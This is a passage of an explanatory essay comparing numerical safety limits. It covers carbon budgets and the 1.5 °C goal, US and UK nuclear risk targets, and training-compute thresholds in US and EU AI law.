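Emissions in 2026 should use up about 43 billion tonnes of this, leaving 217 billion. *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026), from the Global Carbon Project, an international group of researchers, gives a lower estimate of 150 billion tonnes remaining. The project's method is more elaborate, but setting $T_{\text{other}}$ between 0.03 and 0.04 °C would explain the difference. At current emissions of 43.3 billion tonnes a year, 150 billion tonnes would last about three and a half years. *Global carbon budget* (2026), from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, also gives the project's budgets for higher limits.

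| Limit | Remaining budget (billion tonnes) | Years at 2026 emissions |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 °C | 150 | 3.5 |
| 1.7 °C | 510 | 12 |
| 2 °C | 1,035 | 24 |

The remaining carbon budget for 1.5 °C changes with scientists' estimates as well as with emissions. An error of 0.05 °C in the estimate of present warming changes it by 100 billion tonnes, which is more than two years of emissions. The Global Carbon Project (2025) put the budget at 170 billion tonnes. A year later the estimate was only 20 billion lower, although people had emitted more than twice that. Climate Change Tracker's *Current Remaining Carbon Budget and Trajectory* (2026) gives a different estimate, 130 billion tonnes. That estimate was the same as a year earlier, even though people had emitted about 42 billion tonnes, because scientists had found that warming was slightly lower than they expected. In 2018, better methods increased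 the IPCC's budgets by about 300 billion tonnes.

The budget also depends on how sure people want to be of staying below the limit. The 130 billion tonnes gives a 50% chance of staying below 1.5 °C. For an 83% chance, Climate Change Tracker puts the budget at 30 billion tonnes, or about eight months of emissions. Scientists can calculate the budget for each probability, but somebody still has to choose which probability to use. Most headlines use the budget for a 50% chance without stating the probability.

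A global carbon budget also doesn't set each country's share. Unlike sulphur, carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever people emit it, so there is no physical basis for dividing up the budget. The Paris Agreement lets each country set its own pledge.

### Laws, company targets and "12 years"

The pathways quickly entered policy. Britain's Climate Change Committee used the 2018 report when it recommended a target of net zero by 2050, and in June 2019 Parliament adopted that target in place of an 80% cut. New Zealand passed a law later that year that names the 1.5 °C limit. In 2021 the European Union made climate neutrality by 2050 a legal obligation. The Science Based Targets initiative, a private organisation that checks companies' climate plans, used the pathways to set a rule that a company's own emissions must usually fall by at least 4.2 percentage points a year.

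In 2021 a court in The Hague ordered the oil company Shell to cut its net emissions, including those from the products it sells, by 45% by 2030 compared with 2019. The judges took the percentage from the global pathways. In 2024 an appeal court overturned the order. It agreed that Shell has a duty to limit its emissions but found no sufficient scientific consensus on the percentage that one company must cut. The appeal court had the stronger argument, because if global emissions fell by 45%, some companies would cut far more than that and others less.

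Newspapers and campaigners also turned the 2030 milestone into a deadline. It was 12 years away when the IPCC published its report, and the *Guardian*'s headline said the world had 12 years to limit a climate catastrophe. By early 2019 the phrase was widely used, sometimes with the claim that the world would end at the deadline. The physicist Myles Allen, one of the report's lead authors, asked protesters to stop saying that something globally bad would happen in 2030. The report had described 2030 as a point on a path that starts with immediate emissions cuts, and had estimated that warming at the current rate would reach 1.5 °C between 2030 and 2052.

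In *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* (2019), Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues asked the IPCC to challenge the deadline in public. They worried that climate science would lose credibility if the date passed without visible disaster, and that a sense of emergency might justify drastic measures such as reflecting sunlight away from the Earth. In the deadline's defence, delay does use up the carbon budget, and the school strikes and several net-zero laws came in the same year as the slogan, though it is hard to tell how much the slogan contributed to them. But the milestone has already moved, and UNEP's lowest pathway now has greenhouse gas emissions falling by 45% by 2035, compared with 2025. The baseline and the mix of gases differ from those of 2018, but many people will only notice that the same percentage now has a later date.

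Once a carbon budget becomes very small, it can be met only if people later remove carbon dioxide from the air. All of the IPCC's pathways to 1.5 °C with little or no overshoot included removing between 100 billion and a trillion tonnes over the century. The social scientists Silke Beck and Martin Mahony argued in 2018 that assessing such scenarios had made large-scale removal look like a normal part of climate policy before anyone had shown that it could work. The IPCC says it surveys what modellers publish without recommending any of it, and its 2018 report did warn about the limits of removal. Still, the panel influenced which remedies governments considered, even though it had no authority to set the limit.

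### Is temperature the right thing to limit?

David Victor, a political scientist, and Charles Kennel, a former head of the Scripps Institution of Oceanography, made the best-known case against temperature limits in *Ditch the 2 °C warming goal* (2014). They thought the goal was practically unachievable and let politicians appear to act while doing little. They also thought average surface temperature was a poor measure of stress on the climate, because it had risen slowly since 1998 while the oceans kept absorbing heat. They wanted to replace it with a set of "vital signs", including carbon dioxide concentration, ocean heat content and Arctic temperatures.

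The climate scientist Stefan Rahmstorf replied that a pause of a few years makes little difference to a limit on warming over decades, and that few people feel the heat content of the ocean. Later record temperatures supported him on the pause. Knutti and colleagues also concluded that global temperature was the best quantity to limit. It is closely related to many kinds of damage and, through the carbon budget, to emissions. A dashboard of several indicators would describe the climate more fully, but it would make it harder to tell whether the world had missed its goal.

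Victor and Kennel's political objection has held up better. Knutti and colleagues judged that the 2 °C limit had been useful for anchoring discussion but had not produced the necessary cuts. They considered the debate between 1.5 °C and 2 °C largely irrelevant because the next steps are much the same for both. Evidence since then is mixed. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that growth in greenhouse gas emissions averaged 1.7% a year from 1990 to 2015 and 0.8% a year since 2016. Projected warming in 2100 has also fallen, to 2.8 °C under current policies. But solar and wind power spread faster than even optimistic forecasters expected, and nobody can say how much of that happened because of a temperature limit. As with the sulphur treaty, there is stronger evidence that the limit changed targets than that it changed total emissions.

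Another complaint is that a global average doesn't show who gets hurt. The IPCC's sixth assessment found that by 2011–2020 the land had warmed by 1.59 °C and the ocean surface by 0.88 °C. At Copenhagen, Lumumba Di-Aping, the Sudanese diplomat who spoke for the developing countries, protested that 2 °C for the world would mean 3.5 °C for much of Africa. This problem can be partly solved, because warming in most regions rises roughly in proportion to the global average. Seneviratne and colleagues used this relationship in 2016 to estimate that keeping Mediterranean warming below 2 °C would require a global limit of about 1.4 °C. However, a regional temperature still doesn't show who can afford to move or build a sea wall. The small island states dealt with this by arguing for a lower global limit, which was probably the only way to bring their losses into the negotiations.

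### After 1.5 °C

In 2024 the world recorded its first calendar year above 1.5 °C, and September 2026 was 1.63 °C above the pre-industrial average, according to Down To Earth's *Emissions Gap Report 2026* (2026). Neither breaks the Paris limit. The agreement doesn't specify how to measure warming, but scientists generally use averages over about 20 years so that one hot El Niño year doesn't count as a breach. However, an average based only on observations would confirm the crossing about a decade late.

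Meanwhile the legal status of 1.5 °C has risen from an aspiration in 2015 to the main standard, without any amendment to the treaty. In July 2025, after a campaign led by Vanuatu, the International Court of Justice gave its opinion on what international law requires of states. The judges treated 1.5 °C as the parties' agreed primary temperature goal because governments had repeatedly endorsed it in later decisions, notably at Glasgow in 2021 and Dubai in 2023. They also found that each country's pledge must reflect its highest possible ambition and be capable of contributing adequately to the goal. The opinion is advisory, but other courts can use it.

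Four months later, Pierre Friedlingstein, who leads the Global Carbon Project's annual study, called staying below 1.5 °C "no longer plausible" in Technology Networks' *Fossil CO2 Emissions Hit Record High in 2025* (2025). By October 2026 UNEP considered a substantial overshoot unavoidable. Overshoot means exceeding the limit for a time and then bringing temperatures back down. In UNEP's most favourable scenario, warming peaks at 1.7–1.8 °C around mid-century and has about an even chance of returning to 1.5 °C by 2100.

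UNEP used to measure the world's shortfall each year against pathways with little or no overshoot, but it has now switched to this scenario. In UNEP's text, which Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026) reproduces, the gap in 2035 between the most ambitious version of countries' pledges and the new scenario is 16 billion tonnes, compared with 25 billion under the old one. UNEP was open about the change, and the old benchmark was no longer useful in 2026 because it assumed cuts from 2020 onwards. But the switch made the gap more than a third smaller without any cut in emissions. The gap between countries' pledges and their current policies also appears to have narrowed, largely because UNEP took the US pledge out of its totals after the United States left the Paris Agreement, according to Mail & Guardian.

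Returning to 1.5 °C would require removing about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air this century, equal to eight years of emissions. The Global Carbon Project estimates that, apart from tree planting and similar methods, people currently remove less in a year than fossil fuels emit in 30 minutes. Some of the damage would remain after temperatures fell. According to Health Policy Watch's report on a separate UNEP study of overshoot, 5 to 10 centimetres of sea-level rise by 2050 could double flooding across the Indian Ocean and the tropical Pacific. Exceeding the limit for 50 years before returning to it would not meet the request made by low-lying islands.

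The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, insists that "overshoot is not surrender" (The Brussels Times, *‘Overshoot is not surrender’*, 2026). He has a point, since risk rises with every fraction of a degree, and 1.7 °C is much better than 2.8 °C. But a limit that can be exceeded and returned to gives governments a reason to postpone cuts and rely on carbon removal that may never happen. *UNEP climate overshoot report 'risks being call to apathy, not to arms'* (Climate Analytics, 2026) also criticises UNEP's overshoot study for hardly mentioning a phase-out of fossil fuels.

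The Paris Agreement limits temperature but does not mention fossil fuels, and its parties first agreed to move away from them eight years later, in Dubai. Governments met again in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026. The conference presidency's draft, UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), expressed deep concern that warming would peak above 1.5 °C and reaffirmed governments' resolve to pursue that limit. The final version kept the 1.5 °C goal but did not mention fossil fuels. The EU, the UK and several vulnerable countries rejected it partly for that reason, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026), and the conference ended without a joint statement on either the 1.5 °C goal or fossil fuels.

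## Numerical safety goals for nuclear power

In the 1980s, nuclear regulators in the United States and Britain stated the maximum yearly risk of death that a power station could impose on people nearby. The limits on acid rain and global warming, by contrast, are physical quantities and don't specify how many deaths are acceptable. The regulators also had an authority that the IPCC lacks, because nobody may run a reactor without their licence.

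### From imagined accidents to calculated ones

The US Atomic Energy Act of 1954 requires "adequate protection" of the public, and Congress left the regulator to decide what that means. Early regulators could not calculate the probability of an accident, so they imagined severe accidents, made pessimistic assumptions about them and required plants to cope with them, using several layers of protection in case one layer failed. *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), notes that regulators at the time did not directly address the question "how safe is safe enough?" or quantify the risk that people were accepting.

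The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which a team under the MIT engineer Norman Rasmussen wrote for the NRC, made the first full calculation. Its method is now called probabilistic risk assessment. Analysts list the events that could start an accident, such as a burst pipe or a power cut. For each one they work out which safety systems would have to respond, and they use records of pumps, valves and generators to estimate how often those systems fail. They then add up the results:

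$$\text{core damage frequency} = \sum_i f_i \, P(\text{core damage} \mid i)$$

Here $f_i$ is how often event $i$ happens in a year, and core damage means overheating that wrecks the nuclear fuel.

Suppose that in a hypothetical plant a pipe bursts once in 1,000 years and each of two cooling systems fails one time in 100. If the systems fail independently, this pipe will cause core damage once in 10 million years. But if one in ten of the first system's failures has a cause that also disables the second, such as a flood or a shared maintenance mistake, it will cause core damage about once in 900,000 years. That is about eleven times as often, and the failure records of individual components contain little information about such shared causes.

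Rasmussen's team estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. The study's summary compared the danger from 100 reactors to that from meteorites. In 1978 a review panel found that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty, and in January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary.

Two months later, a stuck valve and a series of operator errors caused about half the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania to melt. The accident embarrassed the people who had compared the risk from reactors to the risk from meteorites, but it also supported their method, because the study had identified small leaks and human error as major dangers while regulators had concentrated on large pipe breaks. Investigators in two official inquiries then told the NRC to explain its safety objectives more clearly.

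### The American safety goals

In 1980 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an expert panel that Congress had established to advise the regulator, proposed the first draft, a set of trial goals. It treated the choice of limits as mainly a social and political task. It based some limits on a comparison with coal. Pollution from a coal plant would kill an estimated 10 to 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours, so the committee proposed that a nuclear plant should cause no more than 10 delayed cancer deaths for the same output and aim for fewer than two. It also gave extra weight to accidents that kill many people at once.

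The NRC held two workshops in 1981, published a draft in 1982, revised it in 1983 and tried it out for two years. The final policy of August 1986 has a goal in words, that individuals should "bear no significant additional risk to life and health". To put a number on "significant", the NRC compared a plant's risk with the risks people already run. An American's chance of dying in an accident of any kind was about 5 in 10,000 a year, and the NRC allowed a nuclear plant to add 0.1% to that:

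$$0.001 \times 5 \times 10^{-4} = 5 \times 10^{-7}$$

The limit for prompt deaths is 5 in 10 million a year for people living within a mile of the plant. About 2 in 1,000 Americans died of cancer each year, so the same method gives a limit of 2 in a million a year for cancer deaths, averaged over people within ten miles.

The 0.1% is a judgement applied to an accident statistic. Many in the industry had asked for 1%. The NRC reasoned that 0.1% was low enough for people living nearby to have no special concern about the plant, but conceded that a higher figure would not necessarily be significant. Read literally, the comparison would let nuclear plants become more dangerous if more Americans died in car crashes, although in practice engineers use the fixed figure.

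Both limits apply to the average individual's risk, so the number of deaths they allow rises with the population. The cancer limit allows 0.02 expected deaths a year if 10,000 people live within ten miles, and 0.6 if 300,000 do. The policy also states a qualitative goal for society as a whole, but the advisory committee pointed out in 1985 that the number attached to it was a limit on individual risk. The policy also omits the extra weight the committee gave to large accidents.

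### The working targets

Calculating a neighbour's chance of death means modelling the weather, the population and the evacuation as well as the reactor. Engineers therefore use two targets that come earlier in the chain of events. Core damage should happen less than once in 10,000 reactor-years. A large early release, in which a lot of radioactive material escapes before people nearby can leave, should happen less than once in 100,000. A plant that only just meets the first target will meet the second if its containment building prevents such a release in nine out of ten core damage accidents. If the average neighbour then has at most a 5% chance of dying in a large early release, the yearly risk is

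$$10^{-4} \times 0.1 \times 0.05 = 5 \times 10^{-7},$$

which is the limit on prompt deaths.

The core damage target was in the 1982 and 1983 drafts, but the NRC left it out of the final policy in 1986 and brought it back in 1990 as a "very useful subsidiary benchmark". The 1986 policy instead proposed that a "large release" should happen less than once in a million reactor-years, without defining "large". Staff tried to define it until 1993, when they gave up because they concluded that any definition would make the guideline several orders of magnitude stricter than the limits on deaths. In 2001 the commissioners declined to add the two working targets, which engineers use every day, to the policy, and it was still unchanged when the NRC published its history in 2025.

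None of these numbers is a condition of a licence, because the commissioners decided in 1990 that the calculations were too uncertain. A plant whose core damage frequency is above the target can keep running, but the NRC expects any changes its operator proposes to reduce the risk or leave it the same.

The numbers also limit what the regulator can demand. The NRC may require an improvement beyond adequate protection at an existing plant only if it brings a substantial gain in safety and is worth the cost. Reducing the frequency of core damage by 1 in 10,000 a year counts as clearly substantial, and smaller reductions are harder to justify. The goals could also be used to argue for looser regulation. In 1990 the commissioners noted that a sample of plants posed less risk of death than the goals allowed, and they wondered whether the regulations were too strict.

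### Britain's three regions

The British numbers came out of a planning dispute over a proposed reactor at Sizewell in Suffolk. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the public inquiry, reported in 1986 that the public did not have enough information to understand how regulators judged nuclear safety. He recommended that the Health and Safety Executive, which then licensed nuclear sites, publish guidelines on how much risk was tolerable. The Executive did so in *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), which it revised in 1992.

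The executive distinguished "tolerable" from "acceptable" risks. An acceptable risk is one that people are content to leave roughly as it is. A tolerable risk is one they put up with for the sake of some benefit, while expecting someone to control it and wanting it reduced where possible. Britain's three regions of risk are based on this distinction. Risks at the top are intolerable, those at the bottom are broadly acceptable, and operators must keep reducing those in the middle until they are "as low as reasonably practicable", a legal test that goes back to a 1949 court case about a mining death.

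To place the boundaries, the executive looked at the risks people already ran. Substantial groups of workers, such as miners at the coal face, ordinarily accepted a chance of death of up to about 1 in 1,000 a year, so that became the limit for workers. Members of the public should face a risk at least ten times lower, which gave a limit of 1 in 10,000. This happened to match the average risk of dying on the roads. The lower boundary was 1 in a million, about the same as the risk of being electrocuted at home.

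Michael Barnes led the next inquiry, into a station at Hinkley Point in Somerset, and wanted 1 in 100,000 as the limit for the public. The executive kept 1 in 10,000 for large industrial plants in general. It adopted Barnes's figure as a benchmark for new nuclear stations because it was "broadly achievable and measurable", so feasibility influenced the choice of number, as it did with 2 °C.

The executive was unusually frank about the limits of its authority, and wrote that Parliament and the public, not the regulators, had to weigh the benefits of nuclear power against the risks. Yet the consultation had drawn comments from only 24 organisations and individuals by July 1988, according to Hansard (1988), the record of Parliament.

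### Deaths per person and accidents per plant

Britain's figures of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million are a person's chance of dying in a year. Some papers that use them as models for AI limits misquote them as accident frequencies per plant-year. The difference is large. A reactor that exactly meets the American targets has core damage once in 10,000 years on average, but on the assumptions above, its neighbours' yearly risk of prompt death is 5 in 10 million, 200 times lower than Britain's limit of 1 in 10,000 for the public.

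The mistake is easy to make, because the same numbers appear in the British document with different units. The 1988 version suggested that one considerable accident in 10,000 years across a whole programme of modern reactors would be just tolerable. It also put the chance of an uncontrolled release from a single plant at around 1 in a million a year, before allowing for human error. Newspapers mixed up the units too. The headline of the Independent's *Nuclear disaster 'is million-to-one chance'* gives the chance of a disaster, but the text gives the risk to members of the public.

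| Figure | What happens at this rate | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 a year | A worker dies | UK limit, any industry |
| 1 in 10,000 a year | A member of the public dies | UK limit, any large industrial plant |
| 1 in 100,000 a year | A member of the public dies | UK benchmark, new nuclear station |
| 1 in a million a year | A member of the public dies | UK, broadly acceptable |
| 5 in 10 million a year | An average person within a mile dies promptly | US safety goal |
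| 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year | A reactor core is damaged | US working target |
| 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year | A large early release occurs | US working target |
| 1 in a billion per flight-hour | One particular catastrophic failure occurs | Aviation guidance |

The aviation figure of one in a billion flight-hours also covers less than people tend to assume, because it applies to each kind of catastrophic failure and not to the aircraft as a whole. When regulators devised it, serious accidents happened about once in a million flight-hours, and roughly a tenth of them came from failures of the aircraft's own systems. Regulators wanted new aircraft to have no more than one accident from system failures in 10 million flight-hours. They assumed that an aircraft could fail catastrophically in about 100 ways and divided the allowance equally among them, which gave each a limit of one in a billion.

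The figure also applies only to failures the manufacturer classes as catastrophic. Boeing classed a malfunction of the 737 MAX's new flight-control software as less serious, partly because it assumed pilots would react correctly within seconds. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

### What the calculations changed

Once regulators had a target frequency, whether a plant was safe became largely a question of whether its calculated frequency was below the target. This created a lot of work for people who could do the calculation. In 1988 the NRC asked every American plant to look for its weaknesses to severe accidents. It did not require a probabilistic risk assessment, but by 1995 most plants had produced one, of varying quality. The field developed its own conferences and professional standards. In Britain, designers began to aim for the bottom region, where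 risk is considered broadly acceptable. EDF Energy's *Review of PSA Results*, part of the safety case for a new French-designed reactor, compares the calculated risks with targets that correspond to that level.

The change had advantages. A calculation lets engineers compare a faulty valve with an unreliable generator and fix whichever matters more. The advisory committee acknowledged in 1987 that nobody could predict the risk precisely, but it thought regulators and industry would make more consistent decisions with the goals than without them.

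Risk estimates are weakest for things analysts cannot model well, such as human error and software faults. At Three Mile Island the operators misread their instruments and deliberately turned off the emergency cooling, and at Chernobyl the staff disabled one safety device after another for a test. The Health and Safety Executive admitted in 1992 that there was too little experience to say how often people misunderstand a plant so badly. It judged that such factors would raise the chance of a large release by less than a factor of ten. It would not accept a claim that safety software failed less than once in 10,000 demands, because nobody could test enough combinations of inputs to support a lower figure. Rejecting very low estimates seems a sensible way to handle this ignorance, although the limit of one in 10,000 is also a judgement.

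Analysts can also disagree about similar plants. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, pointed out that two plants in Tennessee, Watts Bar and Sequoyah, had the same reactor design and owner. Watts Bar's calculated accident risk was at first about 13 times Sequoyah's, but only twice Sequoyah's after recalculation. Real differences between the sites could explain part of the gap, but not why recalculation reduced it so much.

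The NRC's safety goals omitted some harms. The agency left sabotage out of the 1983 goals because it had no basis for measuring the risk. The 1986 goals cover deaths but not contaminated land. NRC staff raised this omission in 1997, after Chernobyl had shown how much land an accident could ruin. In 2000 the staff considered a numerical goal for land contamination, but recommended a statement in words instead because they could not predict contamination well enough. The commissioners declined to revise the policy.

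The 2011 meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan made the omission much more obvious. About 150,000 people left their homes, but the accident barely counts against a limit on prompt deaths because nobody died of acute radiation exposure. The advisory committee then supported studying changes to the framework. In 2013 the commissioners chose instead to update the guidance on cost-benefit analysis, and stated that economic losses should not have the same standing as health and safety.

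### Comparing the numbers with real accidents

The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years. At the American target of one core damage accident per 10,000 reactor-years, there should have been about two. Five reactors have had major meltdowns: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is one per 4,000 reactor-years. Critics who also count smaller fuel-melting accidents, such as those at Fermi 1 near Detroit and Saint-Laurent in France, get twice that rate.

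The industry replies that the three Fukushima reactors failed because of one tsunami and should count as a single event. That count gives three accidents, compared with the two expected at the target rate, and three or more would occur by chance about a third of the time. The record therefore does not refute a rate of one in 10,000. It fits less well with the lower frequencies that many plants now calculate for themselves. If every reactor had always had a frequency of 3 in 100,000, the chance of three or more accidents would have been only about 2%.

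The industry also argues that past accidents are weak evidence about present plants. Chernobyl was a Soviet design that became unstable at low power and had no Western-style containment, and operators elsewhere improved their training and equipment after each accident. The United States has had one meltdown in nearly 5,000 reactor-years, compared with the half of one expected at the target rate, and none since 1979. The argument about learning is a good one, but all three accidents involved something that analysts had underestimated or left out. At Fukushima, the operator's probabilistic studies had dealt mainly with failures inside the plant. If people discount each accident because its cause has since been fixed, the accident record can never be used as evidence against the calculated risk.

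More operating experience will settle this only slowly, because the roughly 400 reactors now running will take about 25 years to complete another 10,000 reactor-years. Even if the true rate were one accident per 10,000 reactor-years, there would be a 37% chance of no accident in that time.

### Why regulators could use the numbers

These limits have lasted for about 40 years despite such doubts, in large part because of the institutions around them. A licensing authority can make an operator do the calculation, inspect it and act on the result, so the number affects decisions. Operators have to report equipment failures, which gives analysts data even though meltdowns are rare. Workshops, trial periods and public inquiries let opponents object before the numbers became final, and the Hinkley Point inquiry led to a stricter benchmark. These three features correspond fairly closely to salience,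 credibility and legitimacy.

Dividing the work also helped. In the United States, an expert committee proposed the goals, and commissioners appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate chose the final ones, so the experts did not have to claim that the 0.1% came from engineering analysis.

### The American limits since 2025

In May 2025 President Trump signed *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, an executive order that told the NRC to consider the economic and security benefits of nuclear power alongside safety, and to revise its regulations wholesale. The order's main challenge to existing limits concerned the radiation that plants give off in ordinary operation, which is separate from the 1986 goals.

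Radiation rules are based on the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that every dose, however small, raises the risk of cancer in proportion to its size. Because no dose is completely safe under this model, American operators have had to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" even when they are below the legal limit. The order directed the NRC to reconsider both the model and this requirement, and to consider fixed limits instead.

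The NRC published its proposal in July 2026. *NRC Proposes Overhaul of Radiation Protection Framework* (Kriha, Hill and Craddock, 2026) explains that the agency considered setting a dose threshold below which radiation would count as safe, but concluded that the evidence did not support one. The NRC kept the linear model but proposed replacing the duty to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" with measures that become stricter as doses approach the limit.

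The general limit for the public would stay at 100 millirem a year, although operators could apply for higher limits case by case. Operators would not have to analyse projected public doses below 25 millirem. On the usual estimate of a 5% chance of fatal cancer per sievert (100,000 millirem), 25 millirem a year carries a yearly risk of about 1 in 80,000, roughly 12 times Britain's broadly acceptable level. The NRC is therefore proposing a dose below which operators need not look for improvements, though it has refused to call any dose safe.

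The NRC (2026) said that the proposal "reaffirms current safety standards". The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* (2026) accused the agency of bending to political pressure. The proposal would mostly keep the general dose limits, but the critics are right that it would make the duty to do better than those limits much weaker, and that duty is also a safety standard. The NRC plans to issue the final rule in February 2027, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026).

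A new licensing route for advanced reactors, which the commissioners approved in March 2026, also changes how the NRC judges accident risk by making probabilistic risk assessment central. Applicants who choose this route propose their own risk measures and accompanying objectives, according to Campbell (2026) in *Navigating Nuclear*. The NRC will need experienced staff to challenge those proposals, and it has been losing them. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* quotes Commissioner Bradley Crowell telling Congress that the people leaving were the most senior and that "interns and fellows" would replace them.

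The advisory committee that drafted the first safety goals is also losing influence. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) reports that the NRC issued a rule in November 2026 limiting the committee to the reviews required by law. Unless the NRC receives significant objections, the rule will take effect in February 2027. The committee will then lose its authority to recommend a new regulation and receive an answer within 90 days.

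## Computing-power thresholds in AI law

Nuclear engineers could estimate how often a reactor would fail, but lawmakers who turned to frontier AI in 2023 had no such estimate for models. They instead based their thresholds on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, which developers could count. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets its threshold at 10^25. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California and New York have since adopted the 10^26 threshold in their own laws.

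### Why lawmakers chose training compute

A regulator with a small staff needs a way to pick out the few models worth examining, preferably before release. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a proposal by researchers from universities, think tanks and AI companies, aimed to cover only models that might have dangerous capabilities. It conceded that nobody had a rigorous method for predicting whether a planned model would have them. Computing power was the simplest substitute because developers can forecast it.

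*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the fullest defence of using compute to set thresholds. It points out that cloud providers can check how much compute a customer has used without seeing the model's design. Using more compute also costs more, so a high threshold spares universities and small companies. Heim and Koessler estimate that the compute for a training run of 10^25 operations costs about $7 million, and for 10^26 operations about $70 million, under an optimistic assumption about rental prices.

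The link to danger is much looser, because it depends on three imperfect relationships. Compute is linked to a model's loss (a measure of how badly it predicts text), loss to ability, and ability to harm. Suppose, for illustration, that all three are linear, with a correlation of 0.8 and independent errors. The correlation between compute and risk is then only

$$0.8 \times 0.8 \times 0.8 \approx 0.5 .$$

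Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy for risk" and want regulators to use it only to decide which models to examine more closely.

### Estimating a model's compute

The standard estimate for a language model is

$$C \approx 6 N D,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) and $D$ is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction and about four more when the training process corrects it.

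Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

$$C \approx 6 \times (4.05 \times 10^{11}) \times (1.56 \times 10^{13}) \approx 3.8 \times 10^{25}.$$

This is nearly four times the EU threshold and a little over a third of the American one. Meta's technical paper on the model gives the same figure.

Another way to estimate compute is to multiply the number of chips by their speed and the time they run. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100, a common training chip of the time, performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. At that rate, about 1,000 chips would have to run for a year to reach 10^25 operations. Chips in real training runs often reach less than half their rated speed, so a developer would probably need more than 2,000.

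Some models make the first method ambiguous. In a "mixture of experts", each token passes through only part of the model. DeepSeek-V3, which a Chinese company released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token. The company trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Counting only the active parameters gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU threshold, whereas counting all the parameters gives 6 × 10^25, six times the threshold. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, complained that existing policies did not specify which to count. The smaller figure is the better estimate of the operations that chips perform, but the finished model draws on all its parameters across different tokens.

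Regulators also have to decide which stages of training count. Heim and Koessler recommended measuring only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Later fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the computation, and no more than about 14% in the large models they knew of. The AI Act's recitals also count fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. Heim moved in that direction a year later as a co-author of *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), which advised the EU to count by default all computation that directly contributes to updating the deployed model's parameters. By then, developers had begun to get large gains from the later stages.

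### Where 10^26 and 10^25 came from

The public record contains little about how officials picked either number. Hooker found no justification in any of the policies for choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over another value, and *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) calls the American figure arbitrary. *Frontier AI Regulation* gives 10^26 as an example of a possible threshold. The paper first appeared in July 2023 and was revised that November, a week after Biden's order, so the revised version doesn't establish whether the White House took the number from the paper.

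The American threshold was evidently meant for future models. As of July 2024, Heim and Koessler knew of no model that a developer had officially reported as reaching it. The EU's threshold of 10^25 was just below the leading models of late 2023. When negotiators agreed on it that December, the European Commission said it would cover OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. *Data-Centric AI Governance* gives estimates consistent with this, putting GPT-4 at 2.2 × 10^25 and Anthropic's Claude 2 at 3.9 × 10^24. The EU's threshold therefore reasonably describes where the frontier was when the negotiators met, but nobody had shown that models became dangerous at that level.

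The order's threshold may also have influenced the European one. Hooker thinks the order's initial values probably shaped the European discussion, and she quotes Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist and former White House adviser, who said those values had huge "signaling power". The 2 °C climate limit spread in a similar way, although by then its supporters could at least point to a calculation about past temperatures.

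Biden's order set a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, and it applied almost immediately. A protein model called xTrimoPGLM exceeded it sixfold, but according to Hooker the model did not seem to pose a distinctly different risk from earlier ones. She also noticed that a developer could avoid the lower threshold by keeping biological data below half of the training set. The general threshold of 10^26 would then apply, even if the model remained good at biology.

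### What the thresholds changed

The order required companies to tell the government about training runs above the threshold, describe how they protected the model against theft, and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harm. It did not require them to do any red-teaming. Heim and Koessler argue that the duty to report still put pressure on companies to test, since no company would want to report that it hadn't.

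The EU's AI Act uses a computing-power threshold to give the vague phrase "systemic risk" a practical meaning. A general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the Act presumes this if training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider must then notify the Commission within two weeks and take on extra safety duties, but it can argue that its model poses no such risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as the number of users and the quality of the training data.

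The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 add a threshold for "general-purpose" models. PPC Land reports that a model generally counts as one if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. An earlier working paper had suggested 10^22, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the two texts by the law firm Orrick. Many models reach even the higher figure. The research organisation Epoch AI counted at least 201 that had and another 126 that might have, according to The Stack.

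Another threshold determines when a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes responsible for the result. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the modification must use more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, that is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Fine-tuning typically needs less than 1% of pre-training compute, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes, so hardly anyone who fine-tunes the model will cross this threshold. That protects thousands of small businesses from heavy paperwork, but somebody who removes a model's safeguards with little compute also doesn't take on a provider's duties under this test.

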